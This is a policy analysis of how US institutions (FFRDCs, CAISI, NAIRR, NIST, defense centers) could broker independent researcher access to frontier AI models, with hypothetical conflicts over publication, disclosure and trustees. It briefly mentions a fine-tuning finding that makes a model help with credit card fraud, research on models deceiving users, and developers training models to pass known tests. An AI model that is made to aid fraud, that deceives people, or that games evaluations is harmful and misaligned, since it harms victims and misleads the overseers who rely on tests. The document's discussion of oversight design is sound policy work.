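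At that scale, the full laboratory would have less than $190,000 a year per employee to cover salaries, computing, buildings and administration. It could not match the companies' pay for many people. The federation is counting on researchers who would accept less money to work on important problems and be free to publish, and it points out that many have sought university jobs at much lower salaries. This is plausible, but if researchers come for the freedom to publish, a sponsor that blocked papers would damage recruitment as well as candor.

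The federation wants Commerce to set up the laboratory within two years and estimates that recent centers took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement. Commerce published its first notice for the cybersecurity center in April 2013 and awarded the contract to MITRE 17 months later, in September 2014. These figures leave out the time a sponsor spends finding money and defining the mission before the first announcement.

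The laboratory's mission could also conflict with its objectivity. Commerce promotes exports of American AI, and the laboratory would support that work while evaluating American models. If it found that a leading American model was unsafe, the finding might reduce the exports its sponsor was trying to promote. This conflict could arise without any contractor being involved, so the usual conflict-of-interest rules would be of little help.

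The plan has no procedure for outside researchers to apply for access to models. The laboratory's employees would do the testing, though academics could presumably use any methods it published. The plan includes staff to arrange collaborations with companies and other agencies, but the laboratory would have no power to demand a model from a developer. In these respects it would be a traditional government adviser, closer to the Aerospace Corporation than to a supercomputing center that allocates computing time to outside users.

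### The government's own testers

Under the federation's plan, the laboratory would work closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that is not an FFRDC, and the two would exchange information and perhaps staff. CAISI would also evaluate the laboratory's work. The federation intends this to meet the rule that an agency must have enough in-house expertise to evaluate an FFRDC.

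Commerce created CAISI in June 2025 by reorganizing the U.S. AI Safety Institute. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI's job is to be industry's main government contact for testing AI systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The statement also tasks it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it too both tests companies' systems and supports the companies.

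In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI therefore has early access to models from five competing companies, which few academics have, but this access is for the government's evaluators.

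CAISI has also lost much of its ability to tell the public what it finds. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2026 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on models while they carried out a new executive order. The report relied on unnamed sources, but the lack of public reports was visible, and in August Congress began asking about it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that CAISI was still testing frontier models that summer and had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but that neither the companies nor the rest of the government had any legal duty to act on its findings.

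By November the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that one director had lasted only days in April and the next a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worried that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money. The center receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It had about 30 staff in August, according to a CNN story carried by the California television station KEYT.

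These troubles both strengthen and weaken the case for a National AI Laboratory. They show why researchers might want an employer outside the government. But an office of 30 people with no permanent leader would struggle to judge a laboratory of 700, and the laboratory's sponsor would be the same department that let CAISI's reports stop.

The main rival proposal would keep the work inside the government and fund it adequately. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* summarizes a plan, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, for an enlarged "CAISI+" with special hiring powers, competitive pay and its own high-security computers. CAISI+ would run advanced tests for catastrophic risks and give the president emergency assessments. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

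The CAISI+ plan would address the pay problem by seeking exceptions to the federal hiring rules. It would also exempt companies' sensitive information from the Freedom of Information Act. That might make developers more willing to share information, as the FAA hopes its similar order will do for airlines, but the public would depend more on what officials chose to release.

### Defense centers as assessors

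CAISI paused its reports because of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026. Anthropic had recently restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could surpass nearly all humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order set up a voluntary system for models with advanced abilities of this kind. The government develops secret tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". According to IAPS, an AI policy think tank, the government can then have access to such a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other "trusted partners".

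The trusted partners are to include companies that run critical infrastructure, so they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. The government thus acts as a kind of broker, helping developers choose who receives a scarce model first. But it brokers access for companies that need to defend themselves, whose interests differ from those of a scientist who wants to study the model and publish. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as continuing a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, toward protection against threats like cyberattacks. A researcher studying whether models deceive their users would not fit easily into this system.

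Outsiders also cannot see its rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finished the framework in August but had still not released it in September. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) objects that the framework took shape without published criteria and that nothing requires the government to disclose how it assesses a model. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason does not apply to the criteria for choosing partners.

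In October 2026, Mingyan Liu's policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, proposed giving the testing to existing FFRDCs. Liu objects that the NSA both helps write the tests and decides which models meet the threshold, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. A mistake could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Developers may also decide not to take part because they cannot see the tests or check that the NSA applies them consistently.

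Liu names four centers that already do secret work on AI and cybersecurity: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Defense Department would assign a center to each evaluation, and the developer would give that center access to the model under confidentiality rules. The center would test the model on isolated computers and report, for each threshold, whether the model exceeded it, did not exceed it, or the result was undetermined. The NSA's director would still decide, but would have the center's record to use. The proposal is based on the government's approval process for cloud computing services, in which outside assessors examine a service and an agency decides whether to accept the risk.

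Because these centers already have secure buildings, cleared staff and sponsoring agreements, the department would not have to wait 18 months to create a new one. The Federation of American Scientists memo estimates that the work would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. It would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually, at most about 1% of the 6,053 that Congress allows the defense centers. Testing would account for 20 to 30 of those staff-years and cover 15 to 30 evaluations, or roughly one staff-year per model. The memo calls the staffing estimate very general and hypothetical. Because other projects are already waiting, using even a small share of the cap would displace other work.

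The memo argues that the centers have no stake in the result, because their agreements restrict outside work and developers do not fund them. This is fair for the centers themselves but does not cover their parent organizations. Carnegie Mellon or MIT could take research money from a developer whose model its center was testing. A bigger problem is that the Defense Department, which sponsors all four centers, includes the NSA, so the department would be paying for the check on its own agency. The memo concedes that the centers are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on no check. That seems right for technical errors, but less certain when senior officials want a particular answer.

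Outside researchers would have no role in these tests. One reason the memo gives for preferring centers is that academics usually lack security clearances and secure facilities. The centers' reports would also be secret.

The same memo's second proposal is closer to what an access broker would need. NIST would publish the qualifications for a trusted partner after taking public comments. An applicant might have to show a specific use for early access, adequate security, a benefit to infrastructure in proportion to its own commercial gain, and willingness to keep records of how it used the model. A business relationship with the developer would not disqualify an applicant but could not be the reason for choosing it. The government would recheck partners periodically. Writing the criteria would cost about $2.5 million, far less than the testing.

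The memo cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative as a cautionary example. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, set it up in 2021 to work with companies but never published clear criteria for membership. The first members were mostly large cloud and security firms, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to explain how others could join. Large firms may have had the most to contribute, but without criteria a smaller firm could not tell why it was not a member.

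### The National AI Research Resource

The proposals that put outside researchers first grew out of academics' worry, by 2020, that they had too little computing power and data to build their own models. Studying companies' models concerned them less. *Building a National AI Research Resource*, a Stanford University blueprint by Ho, Huang and colleagues (2021), proposed a National Research Cloud to supply the computing power and data. It recommended starting the cloud as an FFRDC and turning it into a public-private partnership in the long run, according to Route Fifty's *Driving AI innovation through a National Research Cloud*.

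The FFRDC form was attractive because the cloud would have held government data that agencies had never released, and the purchasing regulation already lets centers see such data. Agencies that contributed valuable datasets would have received subsidized computing in return. A broker for AI models would need something comparable to offer developers.

The Stanford plan would also have given lead researchers at American colleges and universities a basic amount of computing by default. Those who needed more could have applied for it, but the basic amount would have been enough for most of them, sparing them the kind of competitive proposal that INCITE requires for its supercomputers. Data would have come in tiers, with public data open to everyone and more sensitive data available project by project.

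Congress ordered a study of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) by a task force from universities, government and private organizations. The NAIRR Task Force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), neither chose nor rejected the FFRDC form. The task force wanted a nongovernmental "Operating Entity", either an independent body or a group of partners, to run the resource day to day. The plan includes FFRDCs as possible partners, as suppliers of computing and data, and as users. The task force wanted the operator to have a stable expert workforce, a high degree of objectivity and freedom to make its own contracts, which are much the same qualities that people seek in an FFRDC. It evidently thought that an organization could have these qualities without being an FFRDC.

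The task force relied more on dividing power than on the operator's legal form. NSF would fund and supervise the operator. An interagency committee would set the strategy and choose the suppliers of computers and data. The operator would run most of the competitions for access, and agencies could also give part of the resource to researchers they already funded. A committee of researchers would advise the operator, and a separate ethics board would hear complaints. An outside evaluator, with a budget of $5 million a year, would check the results. The operator would have to publish an annual report explaining why it had added or dropped a supplier.

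Several of these features, notably the outside evaluator and the separate complaints board, would address problems that the older centers and INCITE have had. But the task force's design has so many committees that it could be slow, and the agencies would still control the money.

The full plan would have cost $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computers, data and other resources. The operator would have needed only $55 million to $65 million a year. The operator's budget is probably the better guide to the cost of a broker if developers supplied the models, though it excludes the cost of protecting model weights and assumes that suppliers want to take part.

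Under the task force's rules, which are narrower than INCITE's, most users would be based in the United States and work for universities, nonprofits, government bodies, FFRDCs or small firms with federal research grants. Researchers at larger companies would get limited access for work in the public interest.

NSF started a pilot in 2024 that has supported more than 800 projects. In September 2026 it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, part of the University of California San Diego, to run a permanent operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin. According to Jamison (2026), in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*, the operations center will oversee the suppliers, run the website where researchers find resources, and train users. Jamison does not describe it as an FFRDC or explain why NSF picked these universities.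 Their experience is a likely reason, since both already lead national computing or data projects for NSF. However, if the resources include their own machines, they will be overseeing themselves as suppliers.

The choice came more than three and a half years after the task force's report, twice as long as the Federation of American Scientists expects a new FFRDC to take. Much of that time probably went to securing money and running the pilot, so the delay is weak evidence of which legal form is quicker. But it suggests that avoiding the FFRDC approval process would not by itself make a broker quick to build.

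The pilot has more than 25 companies and nonprofits as partners. Companies take part by contributing resources, but the task force gave the operator no power to require particular contributions. A developer could donate computing time or ordinary use of a model and still keep the model's internal workings closed.

### Tests, partnerships and hired evaluators

In July 2026 NIST opened the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform for testing companies' models on researchers' questions without revealing either side's secrets to the other. A data provider submits an original, nonpublic dataset and a meaningful task, a developer submits a model, and NIST runs the model on the data in a closed environment, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Training the model on the test beforehand would make the score worthless, and the developer cannot do so because the dataset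 is not public. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs the platform, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, so the platform is separate from CAISI.

This protects researchers' test questions from the companies, which is one of the problems a broker has to solve. But a researcher who contributes a dataset can't explore the model, follow up on a strange answer or examine the model's internals. The first tasks, analyzing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, are also uncontroversial. Taking part is voluntary, and a developer has more reason to enter a contest it might win than to join an investigation of its product's faults.

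The Energy Department's national laboratories have more to offer developers. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* explains that companies are running short of high-quality training data, and that the laboratories can use their supercomputers and experiments to produce specialized scientific data not available on the internet. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to work with them. The laboratories gain some leverage in negotiating access, but they also have a reason to avoid upsetting a valued partner. A laboratory that wanted a company's next model for its own physicists might hesitate to sponsor an outsider's critical study of the current one.

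Developers also admit outside evaluators directly. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of frontier models. Such evaluators can learn much more than ordinary customers, but the company decides whom to invite and what to show them, and its agreement with them governs what they can publish. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful, as does a center whose agreement is up for renewal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for independent evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies. They could see much more there, but their independence would depend on who chose and paid them.

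The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) objects that claims about the safety of AI systems rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. This overlooks CAISI's work, though while CAISI's reports are suspended the public has little besides those sources to rely on. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators, so they would depend less on the companies they assess. Accreditation could also reassure a developer that an unfamiliar evaluator was competent and would keep its secrets. But it would not oblige the developer to give anyone access, and an academic with an unusual question might not want to become an accredited assessor to investigate it.

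## Would the same rules keep an AI access broker neutral?

The FFRDC rules probably wouldn't keep an AI access broker neutral unless the sponsor and Congress added a good deal to them. The rules work best when the risk is that an adviser will try to compete with the companies it advises on. They help less when a developer or the sponsor pressures the broker.

Suppose the Commerce Department sponsors a center that gives outside researchers access to AI models. Three hypothetical developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have signed voluntary agreements to supply their models. Fifty research teams, most of them at universities, use the models. The center's operator is a nonprofit subsidiary of a research institute that also does commercial consulting.

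### A developer asks to delay a damaging paper

One team finds that a few hundred training examples are enough to make Birch's model help with credit card fraud. Birch asks the broker to hold the team's paper for six months, because criminals could use the method before Birch has a fix. Birch also has a new product coming out that spring, and the paper would embarrass the company.

The broker must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, so it should not hold back the paper only to protect Birch. But the subpart on centers in *FAR Overhaul* has no rule on publication and gives an outside author no rights.

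If anything, the general rules on organizational conflicts of interest favor secrecy. Under *Subpart 9.5* (2026), the codified version that the government is now rewriting, a contractor that sees other companies' proprietary information while advising the government must sign agreements with those companies. It must protect the information for as long as it remains proprietary and use it only for the purpose they supplied it for. This rule may not cover a broker that mainly serves researchers, but any developer would insist on similar terms.

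The hard part is deciding what counts as proprietary. Birch's weights and training data clearly do. Birch could argue that the weakness is also proprietary, since the team needed nonpublic access to find it. The access agreement should settle this in advance by listing what is confidential and stating that a model's behavior and a team's test results are not. Birch could then have 30 days to mark confidential passages. If the flaw is dangerous, Birch could have 45 days from the first report to fix it, the Software Engineering Institute's usual period for software flaws. After that, the team could publish without anyone's permission.

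Some weaknesses in AI models can't be fixed quickly, so 45 days will sometimes be too short. An outside referee, chosen jointly by the developers and the researchers, could grant an extension for a stated reason or let the team publish the finding without the instructions for reproducing it.

Birch could still retaliate by refusing to supply its next model. A contract can guarantee access for a minimum period and forbid a developer from cutting off a team because of its findings, but contracts expire. Only a statute could require Birch to renew its contract. It could also protect researchers from lawsuits over tests that followed the broker's rules.

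### The sponsor asks for a team's queries

Another team is testing whether the three models' answers about tariffs are slanted, a subject on which the Commerce Department has strong views. An official asks the broker for the team's queries and the models' replies before the team has published anything.

Here the regulation favors the sponsor. A center must "fully disclose its affairs to the sponsoring agency", and queries that pass through its computers as part of its main work very likely count as its affairs. The Energy Department's standard contract clause for its laboratories, *970.5235-1 Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2010), has similar wording and makes no exception for outside users' work. The broker could argue that the queries are the team's affairs, not its own, or that handing them over would compromise its independence. Neither argument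 is hopeless, but the department that wants the queries also decides whether to renew the broker's agreement.

The sponsoring agreement could define the broker's affairs as its accounts, staffing, conflicts of interest, security incidents and list of projects. It could exclude queries, model outputs and drafts, except where the broker has credible evidence of a crime or a planned attack. Developers should face the same limits, because Alder could learn a lot from watching researchers probe it.

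However, an agreement is a weak way to narrow a duty that the regulation states so broadly, because a later secretary of commerce could argue that the regulation prevails. A statute would be more secure. Congress has already passed something similar for health research, where certificates of confidentiality protect identifiable records about volunteers even from a subpoena.

The broker could also keep fewer records. Airlines remove crew names before they send safety records to MITRE, and a broker could delete queries on a fixed schedule or encrypt each team's queries with a key that only the team holds. But someone has to check that a team using a model without safeguards is not designing a weapon with it, and that requires records. Automated screening and a short retention period, perhaps 90 days, would be a reasonable compromise, though officials could still obtain any queries that had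 not yet been deleted.

### The operator's parent sells services to a developer

The research institute that owns the operator wins a $20 million contract to improve security at Cedar's data centers. The broker's staff have no part in the work, but the institute would lose money if they upset Cedar.

The ban on competing does not help, because it concerns federal contracts and Cedar is a private customer. It also exempts parent organizations. The broker's duty to be free of organizational conflicts is more relevant. One of the two principles behind *Subpart 9.5* is to prevent "conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment", and two of its provisions resemble this case. A contractor that gives technical direction on a weapon without building it cannot consult for a company that supplies the weapon. A contractor that helps a regulator process license applications should not advise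 any of the applicants during the job or for a reasonable period afterward.

Neither provision quite fits, because the broker is not directing a purchase and the applicants it judges are researchers, not Cedar. The provisions also mention the contractor but not its parent.

Congress had a similar problem in mind when it passed the 2022 law on organizational conflicts. The law followed a public outcry over a consultancy that was advising drug companies and the Food and Drug Administration at the same time, according to *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*, a commentary by the law firm Haynes Boone. In 2025, agencies proposed a rule to carry out the law. According to the Federal Register notice, the rule would have covered affiliates and let officials specify in advance which kinds of clients and industry ties a bidder had to disclose. Commerce could have included AI developers among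 them, but the government has not adopted the rule.

Even a clear conflict might not end the arrangement. The head of an agency, or a senior official acting for them, can waive the existing conflict rules in writing if applying them would not be in the government's interest. The waiver goes into the contract file, where Cedar's rivals would not normally see it. Officials can waive only the rules in Subpart 9.5, so the broker would still have a separate duty as a center to be free of conflicts, though Commerce would judge whether it had met that duty.

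A better sponsoring agreement would bar the parent and its affiliates from taking money from any developer while the operator runs the broker and for two years afterward. They could still buy AI services at ordinary prices, since most research organizations now need them. Some operators would lose little. RAND, for example, gets less than 1% of its revenue from companies of any kind. A university would find the ban much harder to accept, because developers pay for academic research and donate computing time. An operator with no parent would be simplest, since nobody would have to track a larger organization's clients.

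### A trustee owns shares in a developer

One of the operator's trustees holds $300,000 of Alder stock and sits on the committee that sets access policy.

The regulation may not cover a trustee's shares, because they are a personal interest and the center's duty concerns organizational conflicts. The government has separate rules on personal conflicts, but according to the George Washington University guide they concern an individual "contractor-employee", and an outside trustee is usually not an employee. The Defense Department's rule on trustees, *235.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2026), covers only board seats and only that department's centers, so it would not apply to a trustee who owns shares and serves at a center that Commerce sponsors.

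The usual remedy is for the trustee to withdraw from decisions about the company. This would not work well with only three developers, because almost any decision about fees, security or publication deadlines affects Alder, and a rule that hurts Birch or Cedar helps Alder. The trustee would have to either miss most of the committee's work or take part in decisions that could change the value of the shares.

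The sponsoring agreement should therefore forbid trustees, senior managers and the people who review proposals to own shares or options in any developer. The ban should also cover their spouses and dependent children. Diversified funds could be exempt, and a new trustee could have 90 days to sell. The Institute for Defense Analyses had Dennis Blair's directorships on file and still let him oversee work on the F-22, so disclosure alone is not enough. Someone other than the trustee's colleagues has to read the disclosure forms and have the authority to act on them.

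This rule would make it harder to hire many of the people who understand frontier models best, because they have worked for a developer and may own stock that they cannot easily sell while the company is private. The broker could hire them as engineers and keep them out of decisions about access and publication.

### The sponsor is in open dispute with a developer

This has already happened between a government department and a developer, though without a broker. In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The two later fell out over how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon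 wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. A judge temporarily blocked the blacklisting later that month. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that the dispute helped Anthropic's competitors. Several small defense AI companies described a surge of interest from the military, and a Pentagon technologist said the department had realized how heavily it depended on one provider.

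The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts, and the courts disagreed. On August 27, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the designations (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

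On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to conclude that building Claude further into its systems was a security risk the law covers. The ruling supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). As of November 20, the court had not announced a decision. Morse thought the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s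 Case Next?*, 2026).

A broker would have to keep working with both sides, but it would not need to decide who was right. If Commerce quarreled with Cedar in the same way, the regulation would still require the broker to be objective and independent, and Commerce to keep its support reasonably steady. But it would not stop Commerce from telling the broker to drop Cedar's model, or from approving only the studies most likely to embarrass Cedar. Commerce could also invoke the broker's duty of full disclosure to ask for its files on Cedar, and use them in court. Cedar's lawyers would foresee this and might advise it to withdraw before Commerce acted.

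The designation would have affected a Pentagon-sponsored broker even more. It could have stopped the research entirely, because the broker would have been a defense contractor using Claude for Pentagon work. The proposal to have four defense centers test frontier models has the same weakness. Without an exemption from the department, those centers might be unable to test the models it considered the greatest risk.

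The sponsoring agreement could require the same admission criteria for every developer, let the broker choose its projects, and bar the sponsor from using the broker's information in purchasing decisions or lawsuits. It could not override a supply-chain order; Congress would have to exempt research on a model from orders that restrict the model's use.

A second sponsor would also help protect a broker against pressure from a single department. By May 2026, two months after the Pentagon's designation, the Commerce Department's testing center had renegotiated its agreement with Anthropic, so a break with one department did not cut the company off from the whole government. Having several sponsors is less protection against pressure from the White House, as the case of the National Center for Atmospheric Research shows.

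### What a broker would gain from the form

Developers would have good reason to prefer a center to another AI company, because a center has no product that competes with theirs. But the rule behind this needs updating. The ban on "quantity production or manufacturing" comes from work on missiles and aircraft, and a center could train a model and release it to millions of people without manufacturing anything in the ordinary sense. The separate ban on exploiting privileged access would probably cover a model that drew on a developer's secrets, but this would be hard to prove. The sponsoring agreement should therefore bar the broker from offering its own models.

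An established operator would also have the advantage of experience with protecting secrets. It would already have guarded buildings, cleared staff and people who check who has seen what. But most of that experience is with design files, cost data and flight records, so the operator would still have to prove that it can protect model weights.

A center can also pay more than the civil service. It could not match the developers' salaries, but a broker has less need to do so than a laboratory that does its own research, because outside teams would supply most of the scientific ideas. The broker would mainly need security specialists, engineers who can run large models, and people who can judge proposals. Some of these people cost less to hire than a leading AI researcher.

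Steady funding may be the most useful feature. A two-year project needs a broker that will last until the project ends. More importantly, a broker with government money can turn down money from developers. If it relied on developers for its budget as well as its models, it would struggle to side with a researcher against them.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that developers have no obligation to a center. A center's special access does not extend to models the government does not have, and all three developers in the example could leave when their agreements ran out.

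The government's purchasing power would probably secure ordinary queries and some fine-tuning for a broker's researchers, but deeper access would need a law. Airlines are a precedent for voluntary access, since they share their safety records with MITRE although no law makes them. But they benefit from learning about each other's near misses, and they have a say in which studies go ahead. The Air Force wrote the Aerospace Corporation's right of access into manufacturers' contracts, and agencies that buy AI could likewise require their suppliers to admit the broker's researchers. But Anthropic put a $200 million contract at risk rather than give up two conditions on how the military used its models, and a developer that felt as strongly about keeping researchers away from its weights could do the same.

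Critics could also object that a center exists to serve its sponsor, so it would not seem neutral in a dispute that involves the government. The best reply is that the sponsor can make fair access the center's mission. If the agreement defined that mission as giving qualified researchers access on equal terms, an official who wanted to favor one group would be asking the center to depart from it. This is a good answer to concerns about petty interference, but it does less to address concerns about disclosure to the sponsor, which the regulation requires whatever the mission is.

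A related problem is that the sponsor does not need the service itself. Under *FAR Overhaul*, agencies may use contracts only when the main purpose is to buy something for the government's direct benefit or use. To support research for another public purpose, they should use a grant or a cooperative agreement. A broker whose users are university scientists seems to belong in the second category. The rules for centers also do not provide for such users. A professor who gets free access is neither a sponsor nor a "nonsponsor," since even a nonsponsor is an organization that pays for specific work.

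The Energy Department's laboratories show that the problem is manageable, because they serve outside scientists under contracts that are also their sponsoring agreements. The department can treat this service as its own need because supporting science is part of its job. An agency like the National Science Foundation could make the same case, and it would not need an ordinary contract, because a sponsoring agreement can take any form if the sponsor labels it as one. A sponsor short of money could still protect work for its own officials first. A separate budget line for outside access would make any cut to that access visible.

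Much of the talent in AI is outside the United States or came from abroad, and a federal sponsor might exclude many of these researchers. The regulation on centers has no nationality rule. The restrictions come from security orders and laws on particular laboratories, and from export controls, which would also apply to a private nonprofit. A broker could exclude fewer people by matching its checks to the level of access. A researcher who only wants to send queries to a public model should not need the same review as someone working with its weights. This would not satisfy members of Congress who want to bar whole nationalities, and a federally sponsored broker would be more exposed to their pressure than a private one.

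Finally, setting up a new center takes a year and a half or more, during which frontier models would change several times. An existing center could start sooner. If its agreement permits nonsponsor work, a foundation or another agency could pay it to run a small pilot while the sponsor went through the formal steps for a permanent broker. The Energy Department's standard clause lets its laboratories accept such work unless their contract provides otherwise. Some of those laboratories also partner with the developers, so whoever paid for the pilot would have to choose a laboratory carefully. Speed is a weak argument for the alternatives, since the National AI Research Resource didn't use the FFRDC form and was still slow to get a permanent operator.

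### The changes a suitable version would need

Having several sponsors would do less to keep a broker neutral than one might expect, unless the agreement also divided their powers. The regulation allows joint sponsorship only if one agency agrees to be the "primary sponsor", and in a joint arrangement "sponsor" means that agency. The primary sponsor therefore receives the disclosures and conducts the five-year review. It must coordinate the review with the other sponsors, but the regulation does not give them a vote.

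The agreement would have to limit each sponsor's control over the broker. It could require most of the sponsors to consent before anyone closed the broker, replaced its operator or excluded a developer, and it could bar any one agency from providing more than half of the money. The National Science Foundation, NIST and the Energy Department would be a sensible group because they support academic research, write AI standards and run large computers, but they all answer to the same president. Some private money would make the broker harder to shut down, provided that the donors met the same rule on shares as the trustees. Otherwise the broker would invite the kind of criticism that RAND received over its largest AI donors.

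The sponsoring agreement could include the limits on the parent's business and on trustees' shares, because the regulation lets a sponsor add terms. Bidders should see these limits before they apply to run the broker. Commerce would have little leverage over an operator that was already in place and would lose a profitable client by accepting them.

A right to publish needs to be in the broker's agreement with each developer, or the developer can object later. It also needs to be in the researchers' own contracts, so that they can enforce it, and in the sponsoring agreement, because the sponsor may also want to stop a paper. The sponsor should have to meet the same deadlines as a developer and have no general power of approval. Classified projects would need separate rules, and researchers should know before they begin whether a project is classified.

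Two changes would require Congress to act. It would need to limit what the sponsor can see, because the regulation requires full disclosure to the sponsor, and it should extend that limit to other agencies and the courts. Otherwise, an official could get a team's queries by asking a different department to demand them.

The other is a legal duty on developers. It could require companies above a certain size to provide specified kinds of access to any project that the broker approves. The weights could stay on the developer's machines. A developer could object by a fixed deadline that a project was dangerous or too expensive, and an independent panel would decide. The government should pay for the computing so that developers could not use cost as an excuse. The European Union's Digital Services Act already similarly requires the largest online platforms to give vetted researchers data for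 studies of systemic risks. Developers would probably challenge an American version in court as a forced disclosure of trade secrets, and the law would have a better chance of surviving if it protected those secrets well.

### A nonprofit or a government office instead

Most of these changes would work equally well for an organization that is not a center. The table compares the three forms under current law.

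| | Center | Ordinary nonprofit | Government office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of pressure | Its sponsor | Its funders, which may include developers | The administration of the day |
| Pay | Can exceed civil-service scales | Can exceed civil-service scales | Civil-service scales, unless Congress makes exceptions |
| Government secrets | Special access under the regulation | Only by separate arrangement | Direct access, subject to clearance |
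| Conflicts of interest | Must have no organizational conflicts, but the rules are weak on parents and trustees | Its own policy, plus the procurement rules on any federal contract | Federal ethics law covers employees' finances |
| Funding | Long-term and without bidding | Grants and gifts that it has to keep winning | Annual appropriations |
| Power over developers | None without a contract or statute | None without a contract or statute | None without a contract or statute, though Congress could add it most naturally here |

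An ordinary nonprofit would be quicker to start than an FFRDC and would not have to disclose its affairs to a sponsor. It could also accept grants from several agencies without giving any of them the powers of a primary sponsor. Its weakness is that its easiest source of money would be developers. A government office could enforce a legal duty, but it would be poorly suited to deciding which researchers deserve access or when they may publish. Administration officials paused the public reports of Commerce's testing center in 2026, and they could as easily hold back an outside researcher's paper if a government office controlled its release.

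A center's main advantages over a nonprofit are long-term funding without competition and special access to government data. A broker would want the long-term funding, but Congress could give a nonprofit a multiyear grant. The broker would need the government data only for a minority of projects, such as tests of whether a model helps with nuclear weapons, and existing centers could handle those. For everything else, a nonprofit chartered by Congress and funded by several agencies would probably be better, with stricter versions of the centers' conflict-of-interest rules. A government office would enforce the developers' duty to provide access but would have no say in who received it.
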